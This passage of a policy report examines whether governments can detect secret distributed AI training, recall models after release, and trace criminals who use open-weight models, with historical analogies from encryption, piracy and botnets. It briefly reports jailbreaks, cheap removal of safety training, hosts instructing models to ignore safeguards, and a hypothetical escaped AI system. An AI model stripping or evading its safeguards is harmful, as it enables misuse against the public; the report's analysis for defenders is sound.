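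A chip registry works better because it doesn't depend on the size of a site. Scattered training is inefficient, so it takes more chips than a conventional run, which gives the people running the registry more chances to notice that some are missing. If many chips stopped reporting their location at about the same time, that would be a warning too. But a registry can't reveal missing chips that were never recorded in it, and for now nearly all chips are unrecorded.

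#### Rewards for informants

Whistleblower rewards need no new hardware and could begin as soon as a legislature approved them. The usual model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from employer retaliation. Rahman says the programme has recovered billions of dollars. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would apply the same idea to chip exports, and Rahman proposes another programme for unauthorised training.

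A secret data centre could have a small, trusted staff, but hundreds of sites need many more people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them might talk. Suppose that each person who knows about an operation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it within a year is then about 10% if ten people know and about 87% if 200 know. Using more sites could let the developer finish sooner, but it would involve more people.

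The 1% is only an illustration, and real insiders do not decide independently. Members of a criminal gang may all fear the same boss, and a technician who installs one server may not know what it is for. Employees of a foreign intelligence service have even less chance to collect a reward, which is why Rahman gives the measure a low rating against states.

The reward also has to be worth the risk. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so an informant would receive at most $300,000 if the same percentages applied. That might persuade a technician but probably not a well-paid researcher. If the group has no assets that a government can seize, there may be no reward. A legislature could avoid both problems by paying fixed rewards from public funds, as police forces often do for information about serious crimes.

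#### Inspections at short notice

Short-notice inspections give operators little time to remove equipment or records. The United States and Russia used them at each other's nuclear facilities under an arms control treaty that took effect in 2011. Rahman thinks they suit distributed training because evidence from one site can expose the rest of the network. But the training run may survive the loss of that site, so inspectors who want to stop it should visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

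Inspectors need at least one address to start from, which has to come from informants or other intelligence. Inspections are therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding an unknown group. Inspections in another state also require a treaty or that state's permission.

#### Following the purchases

Financial intelligence can provide such a lead. American banks must report large cash transactions, and investigators look for customers who split their money into smaller amounts to avoid the rule. An authority could likewise check whether many medium-sized chip orders were funded from the same source. It could also audit an organisation that seems to have bought more hardware than it has declared. A scattered operation leaves more to find, since each site needs its own premises, electricity and internet connection as well as its chips.

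Rahman claims that purchases worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars are "easily detectable" when private buyers make them in market economies. Past chip smuggling suggests that this is too optimistic, since investigators have often traced even very large shipments only after the chips had arrived. Tracing chips that late is enough to punish smugglers, and perhaps to deter others, but not to prevent a three-month training run.

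An investigator can learn almost nothing from the money spent on smaller runs. Cruz gives a rental price of about $50 an hour for a server with eight B200 chips. At that price, all 20 sites in a round of the Covenant run would have cost about $1,000 an hour in total. Many ordinary technology companies spend that much on computing.

### Who could realistically train this way

Large laboratories already spread training across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. These companies want more electricity than one place can supply, and they have no need to hide. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Each site would use more than 800 MW on average, about 18 times as much as the 32,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, so each would be easy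 to see.

The most likely secret user is a state, or a group with a state's protection. It can pay for the wasted compute, and its staff are harder to reach with rewards. A wealthy private group could also try, but it would need a large workforce that all stayed quiet for months. It would also need a good reason to train its own model, because it can already download open-weight models far better than Covenant-72B. It would have more reason if developers stopped publishing their best weights, which is when Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training would matter most.

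Volunteers could one day cross a legal threshold openly. They have to advertise to attract participants, so the project would be easy to track. Lidin and colleagues counted their own contributors from Bittensor's public ledger, and the police could do the same, although the ledger identifies accounts rather than people. Containing the project would be difficult, especially if participants lived in dozens of countries and only some had banned it.

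Small teams and ordinary criminals have little use for spreading out training in secret, since adapting or renting a published model costs far less. An AI system that has escaped its developer would not need to do it either, because it already has its weights.

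## Can a model be recalled once its weights are public?

Whether a government can withdraw a finished model from its users depends largely on who holds the weights. In June 2026, the United States government made Anthropic withdraw a closed model worldwide in one evening. The weights of a Meta model leaked in 2023, and the company never got them back.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government sent the company an order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real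 time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), his stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic objected that the letter contained no details. It believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards.

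Anthropic later traced the order, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which usually publishes its weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if it is right, the ability that had caused the alarm was still available in other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

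Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after it imposed them, and customers regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

The order was a fast and complete way to contain a model, and it required only one letter to one company. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other department had reviewed the order beforehand and that no such review was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). Lawyers doubted that export law covered remote access to a model, but the government threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, complied before disputing the order.

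The order was also crude. The government wanted to keep the model from foreign intelligence services, but the order cut off American customers too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end. If a thief had copied the weights on 11 June, the thief could have kept using the model after the order cut off everyone else.

### The LLaMA leak

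Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anybody download the weights through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users download parts of a file from one another, so there is no central server for a court to shut down.

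Meta sent copyright takedown notices to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Some pages disappeared, but the BitTorrent copies kept circulating. Within days, a programmer had released software that could run the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, including most businesses. After that, Meta had little reason to try to remove the old copies.

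Meta's case is only a partial test of what a state could do. Meta was a private company enforcing a licence and could not search anyone's home, and it gave up its policy of restricted access within five months. Police with warrants could have deleted more copies, but to contain the model they would have had to delete practically all of them.

### The arithmetic of recall

Suppose that 1,000 people have each saved a copy of a model. The police find and delete each copy with a probability of 99%, and success with one copy has no effect on success with another. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

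0.99^1000 ≈ 0.000043, or about 1 in 23,000.

If the police had a 99% chance of deleting each of 1,000 copies of a model, ten copies would survive on average, and the owner of any one of them could make more. To have even a 50% chance of deleting all 1,000, the police would need a success rate of about 99.93% on each copy. The task is much easier when there are few copies. With ten, a 99% success rate on each would give the police about a 90% chance of deleting them all.

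The calculation assumes that the copies are independent, but real copies are not. This can make a complete recall more likely, or impossible. If all 1,000 copies are on one company's servers, a single order may delete everything, and the chance of a complete recall is close to 99%. But if the police are certain to find 990 of the copies and the other ten are in a country that refuses to cooperate, the chance of a complete recall is zero, even though the average success rate is still 99%.

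A newly leaked model may resemble the first case for a few hours if the thief has put it in only one place, but a model published by its developer soon resembles the second. The calculation also assumes that the number of copies stays at 1,000, but news of a recall would probably lead some people to save their own copies.

The figure of 1 in 23,000 therefore illustrates how much harder it is to remove every copy than nearly every copy, and is not a forecast. Removing nearly every copy may be enough if the aim is to make a model less convenient for petty criminals, but it isn't enough if a single group with the model could cause a disaster.

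### What a hosting site can remove

Most people who want an open-weight model download it from Hugging Face, and a US order could make the company take it down. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, considers this worthwhile. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that nobody can roll back a release, but halting downloads can still slow the spread.

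How much removing a model from its host site slows its spread depends on how soon the removal happens. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, takes up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on a single 2-terabyte drive. Downloading it takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, which is fast for a home connection, and about a day and a half at a tenth of that speed. If Hugging Face removed the file within an hour, few private users would have a complete copy, although companies with faster connections might. After a week, anyone who badly wanted the model would have it. An authority would have even less time to stop the spread of small models, which can download in minutes.

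Late removal still has some effect. Casual users may give up when the usual link stops working, and people who have altered the model lose the most convenient place to publish their versions. But someone may upload the model again under another name. UK AISI suggests that identifying marks in the weights could help trace these copies, though a determined person can defeat the marks, and hosting sites would have to build the checks into their systems. An American order also does not directly bind similar sites abroad, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China.

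A developer can speed up a model's decline by offering a better and safer replacement. Something like this happened to the original LLaMA, which few people now have reason to use because much better models are free. But a replacement attracts ordinary users, while a criminal whose version already does what he wants has no reason to switch.

UK AISI warns that people can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards from published models, which makes recall more important. A government therefore can't make a dangerous model acceptable just by requiring its developer to train it to refuse harmful requests before publishing it.

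### How far open-weight models lag behind

Withdrawing a closed model limits access to its capabilities only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Using an index that combines the results of many tests, Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. The margins of error on these two scores overlap, so a lag measured for a single model is much less certain than it looks.

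The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. For hacking, the ability that caused the trouble over Fable 5, the best figures are in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

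UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025, at a cost of roughly $46 per attempt, compared with $85 for the closed model.

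UK AISI considers the network result the weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks, which had no defenders trying to stop the attack. It also warns that the recent lag may not predict the next one. Two closed models released in April 2026 were far better at hacking than any earlier model, and UK AISI did not know whether open-weight developers would match that jump as quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a lag at the longer end of the range, judging GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

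These figures are all recent and agree reasonably well. A suspension like the one in June can give a government some months, but probably not years, in which a dangerous ability is available only through companies it can influence. Defenders can use that time to prepare.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI tested how well the model could hack, and they published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

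In the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to write code to exploit them. It never gained full control of the software, but the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

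Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models, but UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it access and told it to. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, four days after the assessment. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company released them under a modified version of a common open-source licence, along with a technical report and some of its training software. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 40 times as many as Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet.

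The authorities knew the developer, the release date and roughly what the model could do in advance. But Moonshot is based in Beijing, so only the Chinese government, not the British or American government, could order it to keep the weights private.

### Will China restrict open releases?

Webster (2026) argues in an August analysis, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that China's government can certainly stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Officials evidently did not regard Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They also had reasons to like it, since open models spread Chinese technology around the world, bring start-ups investment and talent, and undercut American companies' prices. Open models also suit developers who can't get enough chips to serve all their users themselves.

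In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as a commitment to open models. Webster points out that the speech also called for security and controllability, and for better measures against loss of control. He concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead China to stop companies from publishing model weights. People in China have to identify themselves to get online, and the police can trace most attempts to reach a large audience, with or without AI. He thinks a serious cyberattack is a more likely trigger, especially if investigators blamed a Chinese model for it. A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might have the same effect. Even then, China might require companies to remove dangerous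 material from the training data instead of stopping publication.

He also suggests that Chinese officials may feel it is safe to wait, because their companies' models are about six months behind the American ones and any new danger should appear in the United States first. This is plausible for accidents and strange behaviour, which a developer may notice during testing. It is less reassuring about misuse. An American company can watch its customers and block the dangerous ones, so a closed model may cause little harm in its first six months, but an equivalent open model would not have this protection.

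Companies may also stop publishing for commercial reasons. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba kept the strongest model in its Qwen 3.6 series closed, probably to sell access through its own cloud business. It resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. A Chinese ban would not end the supply either. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a newer version of one of its closed models.

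### Would a ban bind only the law-abiding?

The usual objection to banning an open-weight model is that only honest people would obey. The AI reporter Tony Peng says, "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." He argues that a US ban would keep the model from American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad would still download it.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, quotes Peng and disagrees with him in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He compares the objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Many countries restrict guns anyway, and he believes they are much safer for it. Governments also prohibit copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, although some people break those laws too. He expects a ban to push dangerous models into the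 same underground markets as stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies and users would not go.

MacCarthy wants the government to assess open-weight models for risk, as it does closed models, and to ban only the ones that fail. He calls banning them all a terrible idea. The US programme of voluntary safety reviews apparently doesn't cover open-weight models.

The comparison with guns works better for future models than for existing ones. Confiscating a gun takes it out of circulation, but deleting a model's weights from one laptop leaves copies on thousands of others. New guns, however, come from factories, and a law that restricts manufacturers and dealers can reduce the supply. The most capable open-weight models also come from a small number of companies that can't easily hide, so governments can enforce a rule against publishing a dangerous model while its developer still has the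 only copy.

Peng's objection is therefore a strong argument against trying to recall Kimi K3, but a weak one against a rule that stops an American company from publishing its next model. Existing models would stay in circulation under such a rule, but they would gradually fall behind. An old model becomes less useful for hacking as defenders use newer models to find and repair the flaws it can exploit, but its help with a biological weapon does not go out of date in the same way.

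MacCarthy goes too far when he claims that criminals would have to get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on a large American cloud service. The people who downloaded LLaMA through BitTorrent needed neither. His claim is more convincing for the largest models. Webster notes that running these at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars, so many people who had the file would still need to rent chips. For a small model on a laptop, a ban would depend almost entirely on deterrence, and neither Peng nor MacCarthy offers evidence of how many people it would deter.

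The harm to honest users is easier to see. They would lose models that they can run privately, adapt to their own work and keep unchanged for as long as they like. Safety researchers would also lose out, because some of their experiments, including some at UK AISI, require access to the weights. A narrower ban would reduce these losses, which is a good argument for MacCarthy's version.

A narrow ban requires a reliable way to tell which models are dangerous. UK AISI recommends giving testers full access and having them alter the model themselves before they judge it. This is a response to critics who say that testing an open-weight model is pointless because criminals will use an altered version. UK AISI also recommends that developers filter dangerous material out of the training data. In a study with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, it found filtering more than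 ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. Filtering seems most promising for specialised knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen. It would be harder to apply to hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

None of this binds a company in Beijing. MacCarthy accepts that jurisdiction is the real weakness of a ban. He proposes that the United States admit only models that comply with its safety rules, which would give China a reason to cooperate. The threat of exclusion might have some effect even on companies that give their models away. According to Webster, Moonshot seeks a share of the revenue other companies earn by hosting its models, and an American ban would put the part from American hosts at risk.

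## Can the police see who is running a model, and for what?

Even if the police can't recall a model, they may still be able to find the people who use it to commit crimes. How much they can learn depends mainly on whose computer runs the model, as the table shows.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model on a hosting provider | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the customer's account and payments | The developer | The hosting provider | The chip rental company, if there is one |
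| Who may have the requests and answers | The developer | The hosting provider, if it saves them | Only the user |
| Who can cut the user off | The developer | The hosting provider | The chip rental company, if there is one |

### What developers notice

OpenAI learned a great deal about the Cambodian scam network whose accounts it closed in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp. The scammers used ChatGPT to write to victims, forge passports and legal notices, and do office work such as recording their workers' debts and fines. Some of their conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI concluded that the network was probably in or near the border town of Poipet and that some of the scammers might themselves be victims of trafficking.

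OpenAI closed the accounts and gave "relevant indicators" to other companies and the authorities. In reports like this, indicators are usually details such as account names and internet addresses, which police can use as leads. OpenAI doesn't name the authorities or mention any arrests.

In October, OpenAI reported on two propaganda operations, one Russian and one Iranian. According to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, the Iranian group invented seven journalists and got almost 100 articles into about a dozen publications. OpenAI could tell that internal reports seemed to exaggerate the campaigns' success. It banned the accounts and shared information about both operations with the authorities.

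A biology case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was harder to judge. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* reports that a user asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to help write a grant application for research aimed at making chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. Such work can also lead to better vaccines, and the researchers appeared to be civilians, but Anthropic was more suspicious because they planned to do it at a military institute. It could not have reached that judgement from the scientific content alone. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its cases with the authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to the company.

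Developers also choose which cases to publish, and nobody outside can count the ones they missed. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but we can't tell from that figure what share of the hackers it caught.

Closing an account stops a criminal on only one service, and perhaps not for long. OpenAI says large scam centres very often try to start again and change their behaviour to avoid detection. Some told the model to leave out em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, so one developer may have only part of the evidence.

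A developer may not know who its customer is either. An email address, a payment card and an internet address can lead police to a person, but criminals steal cards and disguise their addresses. In June, Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign.

### Hosting providers and their filters

A hosting provider can have much the same records as a developer, but it may watch them less closely. RUSI distinguishes refusals that a model learns in training, which fine-tuning can remove, from classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Classifiers run on the provider's own computers, where the customer can't reach them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to oversee models in use, notes that such outside controls can still work after somebody has altered the model.

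RUSI read the public documentation of five prominent providers: Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI. None documented a mandatory external filter on every prompt and output. Where they offered filters, they generally left customers to switch them on or build them in. The providers may have other, unpublished measures against abuse, and a company without a filter can still keep logs. But many providers sell access to the same models, so a criminal can look for one that doesn't screen requests.

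### What British police could demand

The main British law on this kind of evidence is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It allows an authorised officer to require a telecommunications operator to hand over communications data, such as who used a service, when and from where, but not what they wrote. The Act defines operators broadly enough to include companies that help people in the UK create, manage or store messages sent over a network, including messages between a person and a machine. A firm that carries a British user's prompts to a model and returns the answers would therefore probably qualify. But the point seems unsettled, and RUSI wants the government to clarify how the powers apply before criminals routinely use open-weight models.

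Prompts are content, so the police need stronger authority to read them. If the company has saved the prompts, a judge can order it to hand them over. To read prompts as the user sends them, the authorities need an interception warrant, which only a few agencies can apply for. British courts generally do not admit intercepted material as evidence, so saved prompts are more useful for prosecuting a criminal, and interception is more useful for tracking one or stopping a crime in progress.

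A provider that doesn't save prompts can't give them to the police. The government can order an operator to keep communications data for up to 12 months, but not the content of the communications. The police might then learn when a suspect used a model, but not what he asked it.

Many large hosting providers are American. Under an agreement that took effect in 2022, British authorities investigating serious crimes can send orders for data directly to American companies instead of going through the US government. The UK has no similar agreement with China, so a British officer who traces a suspect to a Chinese provider would have to ask for help through much slower diplomatic and legal channels, and might not get it.

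### Running a model without a provider

A criminal can avoid the developer and the hosting provider by self-hosting. RUSI estimates that the hardware for a leading open-weight model costs £220,000 to £260,000 to buy or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent, so buying becomes cheaper after roughly six to eight months, leaving aside electricity. Buying also leaves fewer traces for investigators, because it involves one large purchase, whereas a renter makes regular payments and uses a machine in another company's building.

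Smaller models cost far less to run. Their weights often come at 16 bits per parameter, but users can compress them to four bits with some loss of quality. At four bits, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 is nearly 400 times as large. The small model is much less capable and would be a poor choice for a complicated attack on a company's network, but it may be good enough to translate a romance scammer's messages.

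RUSI cites Palisade Research, which removed the safety training from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in about five minutes, for less than a dollar. The 70-billion-parameter version took well under an hour.

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that people who run a model privately can also disable watermarks, the hidden patterns that some developers add to make a model's output recognisable. That makes it hard to connect a phishing email with a particular model, let alone with the person who ran it. De Gregorio also mentions Xanthorox AI, a hacking model that appeared on criminal forums in early 2025 and runs on private infrastructure.

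### The models anyone can find

Some self-hosted models are visible from the internet because their owners have left them open. In January 2026, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, published *Silent Brothers*, which describes its search for such models with Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet. They looked for Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is on, but changing one setting can open it to anyone on the internet.

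Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 175,108 machines running Ollama in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for about three-quarters of all observations. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, and most models used four-bit compression, so ordinary hardware was enough for much of this activity.

Nearly half of the hosts offered models that could use software tools. On at least 201 hosts, about one in 900, the owner had added standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The real number is probably higher, because SentinelLABS could read only the instructions that hosts made public.

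The researchers could not classify the network behind 16 to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method. SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous, which is a little misleading because police may still be able to trace an unclassified address by asking the internet company that assigned it. Even when a network is classified, a label such as "home broadband" doesn't identify anybody by itself.

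The search reveals little about careful criminals. It could not find copies of Ollama with the default settings or models running in other programs, and it did not show what people used the models for. The owner of an exposed model also may not be the person misusing it. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can run their own work on these machines while the owner pays for the electricity, so if police trace scam messages to a student's computer, the student may be another victim.

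A scan like this could still help contain some misuse. Cloud companies could quickly disable exposed models on their own servers, and SentinelLABS found that about a third of the hosts were on the largest cloud companies' networks. Internet providers could warn customers who run exposed models at home, but the authorities would usually depend on the owner to change the setting.

### Evidence outside the model

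A criminal who runs a model on rented chips still has an account with the rental company. The company knows how the customer paid and which internet addresses connected to the server. With a court order, police may be able to get a copy of the server's disk, including the model, saved prompts and any stolen data. Encryption can make that copy unreadable, and a customer who expects trouble can delete everything before the order arrives.

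If the police have a suspect, they can seize laptops and phones. These may contain downloaded model weights, old conversations or the scripts that sent messages to victims. British police can require a suspect to give up a password. Refusal carries a sentence of up to two years, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse images. Someone who expects a much longer sentence for the original crime may still refuse.

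Payments are often a better place to start, because a fraudster has to collect money from victims. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 analysis of ransomware (malicious software used for extortion), argues that new business methods helped this crime more than new technology did. Cryptocurrency, for example, gave the gangs a cheap and reliable way to cash out. It can also help the police, because many cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every transaction, and exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money often have to identify their customers.

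The same analysis discusses JADEPUFFER, a recent case of ransomware run partly by an AI agent. A person still chose the targets, built the infrastructure and supervised the attacks. As long as that is normal, detectives can look for the person without identifying the model. This helps much less when the crime brings in no money. Someone who wants to release a pathogen collects no ransom, and the police need to find that person before there are victims.

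### Checking customers and reading prompts

Making hosting providers check their customers could improve the records. Such checks are easier for training models than for using them, because training involves a few customers who rent many chips for months. Ansari points out that people who use models send huge numbers of small requests, often through automated programs, and can divide them among several accounts. Many customers are also businesses with their own users, so a hosting provider may know which company pays for a chatbot but nothing about the people who talk to it.

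Mandatory filters would go further and check every prompt. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them concern serious crimes. A filter that catches 95% of the criminal conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones would produce 95 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones a day, so more than 99% of its warnings would be false. These mistakes are a nuisance if the filter only blocks an answer, but if the provider sends every warning to the police, they get thousands of innocent people's private conversations each day.

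These numbers are invented. A provider could reduce false alarms by having staff review the warnings or by looking for suspicious behaviour over many conversations, but staff would then read more private material, including questions about illness, debt or a marriage. Ansari considers privacy a bigger obstacle here than in training, because monitoring individual requests reveals what people are asking about.

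The Internet Society (2025), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, has a related objection to the UK's existing powers. The government can require some providers to give notice before they change their technology, and to hold back changes while they challenge a government order. If these duties applied to a hosting provider, they could delay it from improving its encryption or ending its storage of prompts.

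Identity checks would intrude less than universal filters. The provider would record who its larger customers are, and police would need a court order to see what a particular customer had written. The checks would mainly help police punish people after a crime. They might also deter some people from using an account in their own name, but they would do little to contain a model. Ansari found commercial technology already in use for 15 of the 20 oversight methods he examined, but he considers them reliable only when the provider cooperates and the user has limited or moderate skills. A provider that wants criminal customers can lie about which model it runs or whom it serves.

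It could also operate from a country that doesn't require checks. An open-weight model works just as well on a foreign server, and customers can reach it over the internet. A government can apply its rules to foreign companies that want to do business in its territory, and the UK has begun moving towards this. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause proposed in October that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and impose sanctions on those that refuse to comply. The clause is part of a cyber security bill and would cover companies whose models support services such as energy supply, so it isn't designed to find criminal users.

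Smith opposes the clause, partly because Britain depends on foreign models. She cites research that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Those figures don't measure the effect of customer checks, but a small hosting provider might well decide that British customers weren't worth the paperwork. Honest users would then have fewer services, and criminals could still use a foreign provider that didn't check its customers.

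Tougher checks might also drive some criminals off hosted services, and police would then lose some of the records they can get now. RUSI argues in its ransomware analysis that criminals generally keep using a method that works until something cuts into their profits. Many may therefore stay on hosted services as long as those are convenient. If checks made the services inconvenient, a petty fraudster might settle for a weaker model on a laptop, and a rich gang could buy its own server.

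## How has policing fared against other software that copies easily?

Governments have spent more than thirty years trying to control software that anyone can copy. They have pursued its authors, distributors and users, and seized servers and money. In several cases, researchers measured what happened next. The five cases below range from encryption in the 1990s to AI models that offenders adapt to produce images of child abuse.

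### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. The aim was to contain it, because American intelligence agencies wanted people abroad to keep using codes that the agencies could break.

In June 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a weapon, and closed the case in 1996 after three years without charging him. By then his supporters had noticed that the export rules did not cover books. MIT Press printed PGP's source code in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back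 into a working program.

The controls had more effect on companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave most foreign customers a version with 40-bit keys, which have 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995, a French researcher with access to about 120 workstations took eight days to find one of these keys by trying possible values.

When the US restricted exports of strong encryption, foreign companies supplied it instead. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government dropped most of the controls in January 2000, under pressure from software companies and after courts had begun to treat published code as speech. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed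 support for them.

The controls failed completely against PGP but probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years. Only the intelligence agencies know what they read during that time.

### File sharing

Police played almost no part in the most famous closure of a file-sharing service. Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs stayed on the users' machines, but the index of who had which song was on the company's servers. Record companies sued Napster within six months, and a federal court ordered it to keep their songs out of the index. Napster shut down in July 2001, and without the index its tens of millions of users could not keep sharing songs this way.

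Many of them moved to other programs. BitTorrent, which appeared the same month, doesn't need a company's index, although most people find files through websites that list them. Swedish police seized the servers of the best-known of these sites, The Pirate Bay, in May 2006, but it was back online within three days. A court later sent its founders to prison, and the site was still running after they had served their sentences.

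American record companies also pursued users, taking legal action against about 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2006) tracked sharing during the first lawsuits and found that most heavy sharers offered fewer songs afterwards, though there were still plenty to download.

Economists have measured the effect of later enforcement, with mixed results:

- US authorities closed Megaupload, a file-storage site, in January 2012. Danaher and Smith (2014) estimated that this raised two film studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5% over the next 18 weeks.
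- German police closed the video site Kino.to in 2011. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) found that users quickly switched to other pirate sites, and that the market became more fragmented, which would make the next closure harder.
- British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, and Danaher and colleagues found no resulting increase in the use of legal services. When the courts blocked 19 sites in 2013, the sites' former users increased their use of paid streaming by around a tenth.

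The British results suggest that enforcement works better when it removes many of the convenient alternatives at once. Legal services were also improving throughout this period, and they may have done more than the courts to reduce piracy. None of these measures contained the files, and a determined person can still find them.

### Botnets

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals control through malicious software, or malware, usually without the owners' knowledge. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords and install ransomware.

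In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, one of the largest botnets. The US Justice Department had counted 1.6 million infected computers over the previous ten months. In April, German police used the captured servers to send victims' machines a file that deleted Emotet. By November, criminals had rebuilt Emotet, using another botnet to install it. The security company Lumen counted about 130,000 infected machines over the next few months, less than a tenth of the earlier figure, though over a shorter period.

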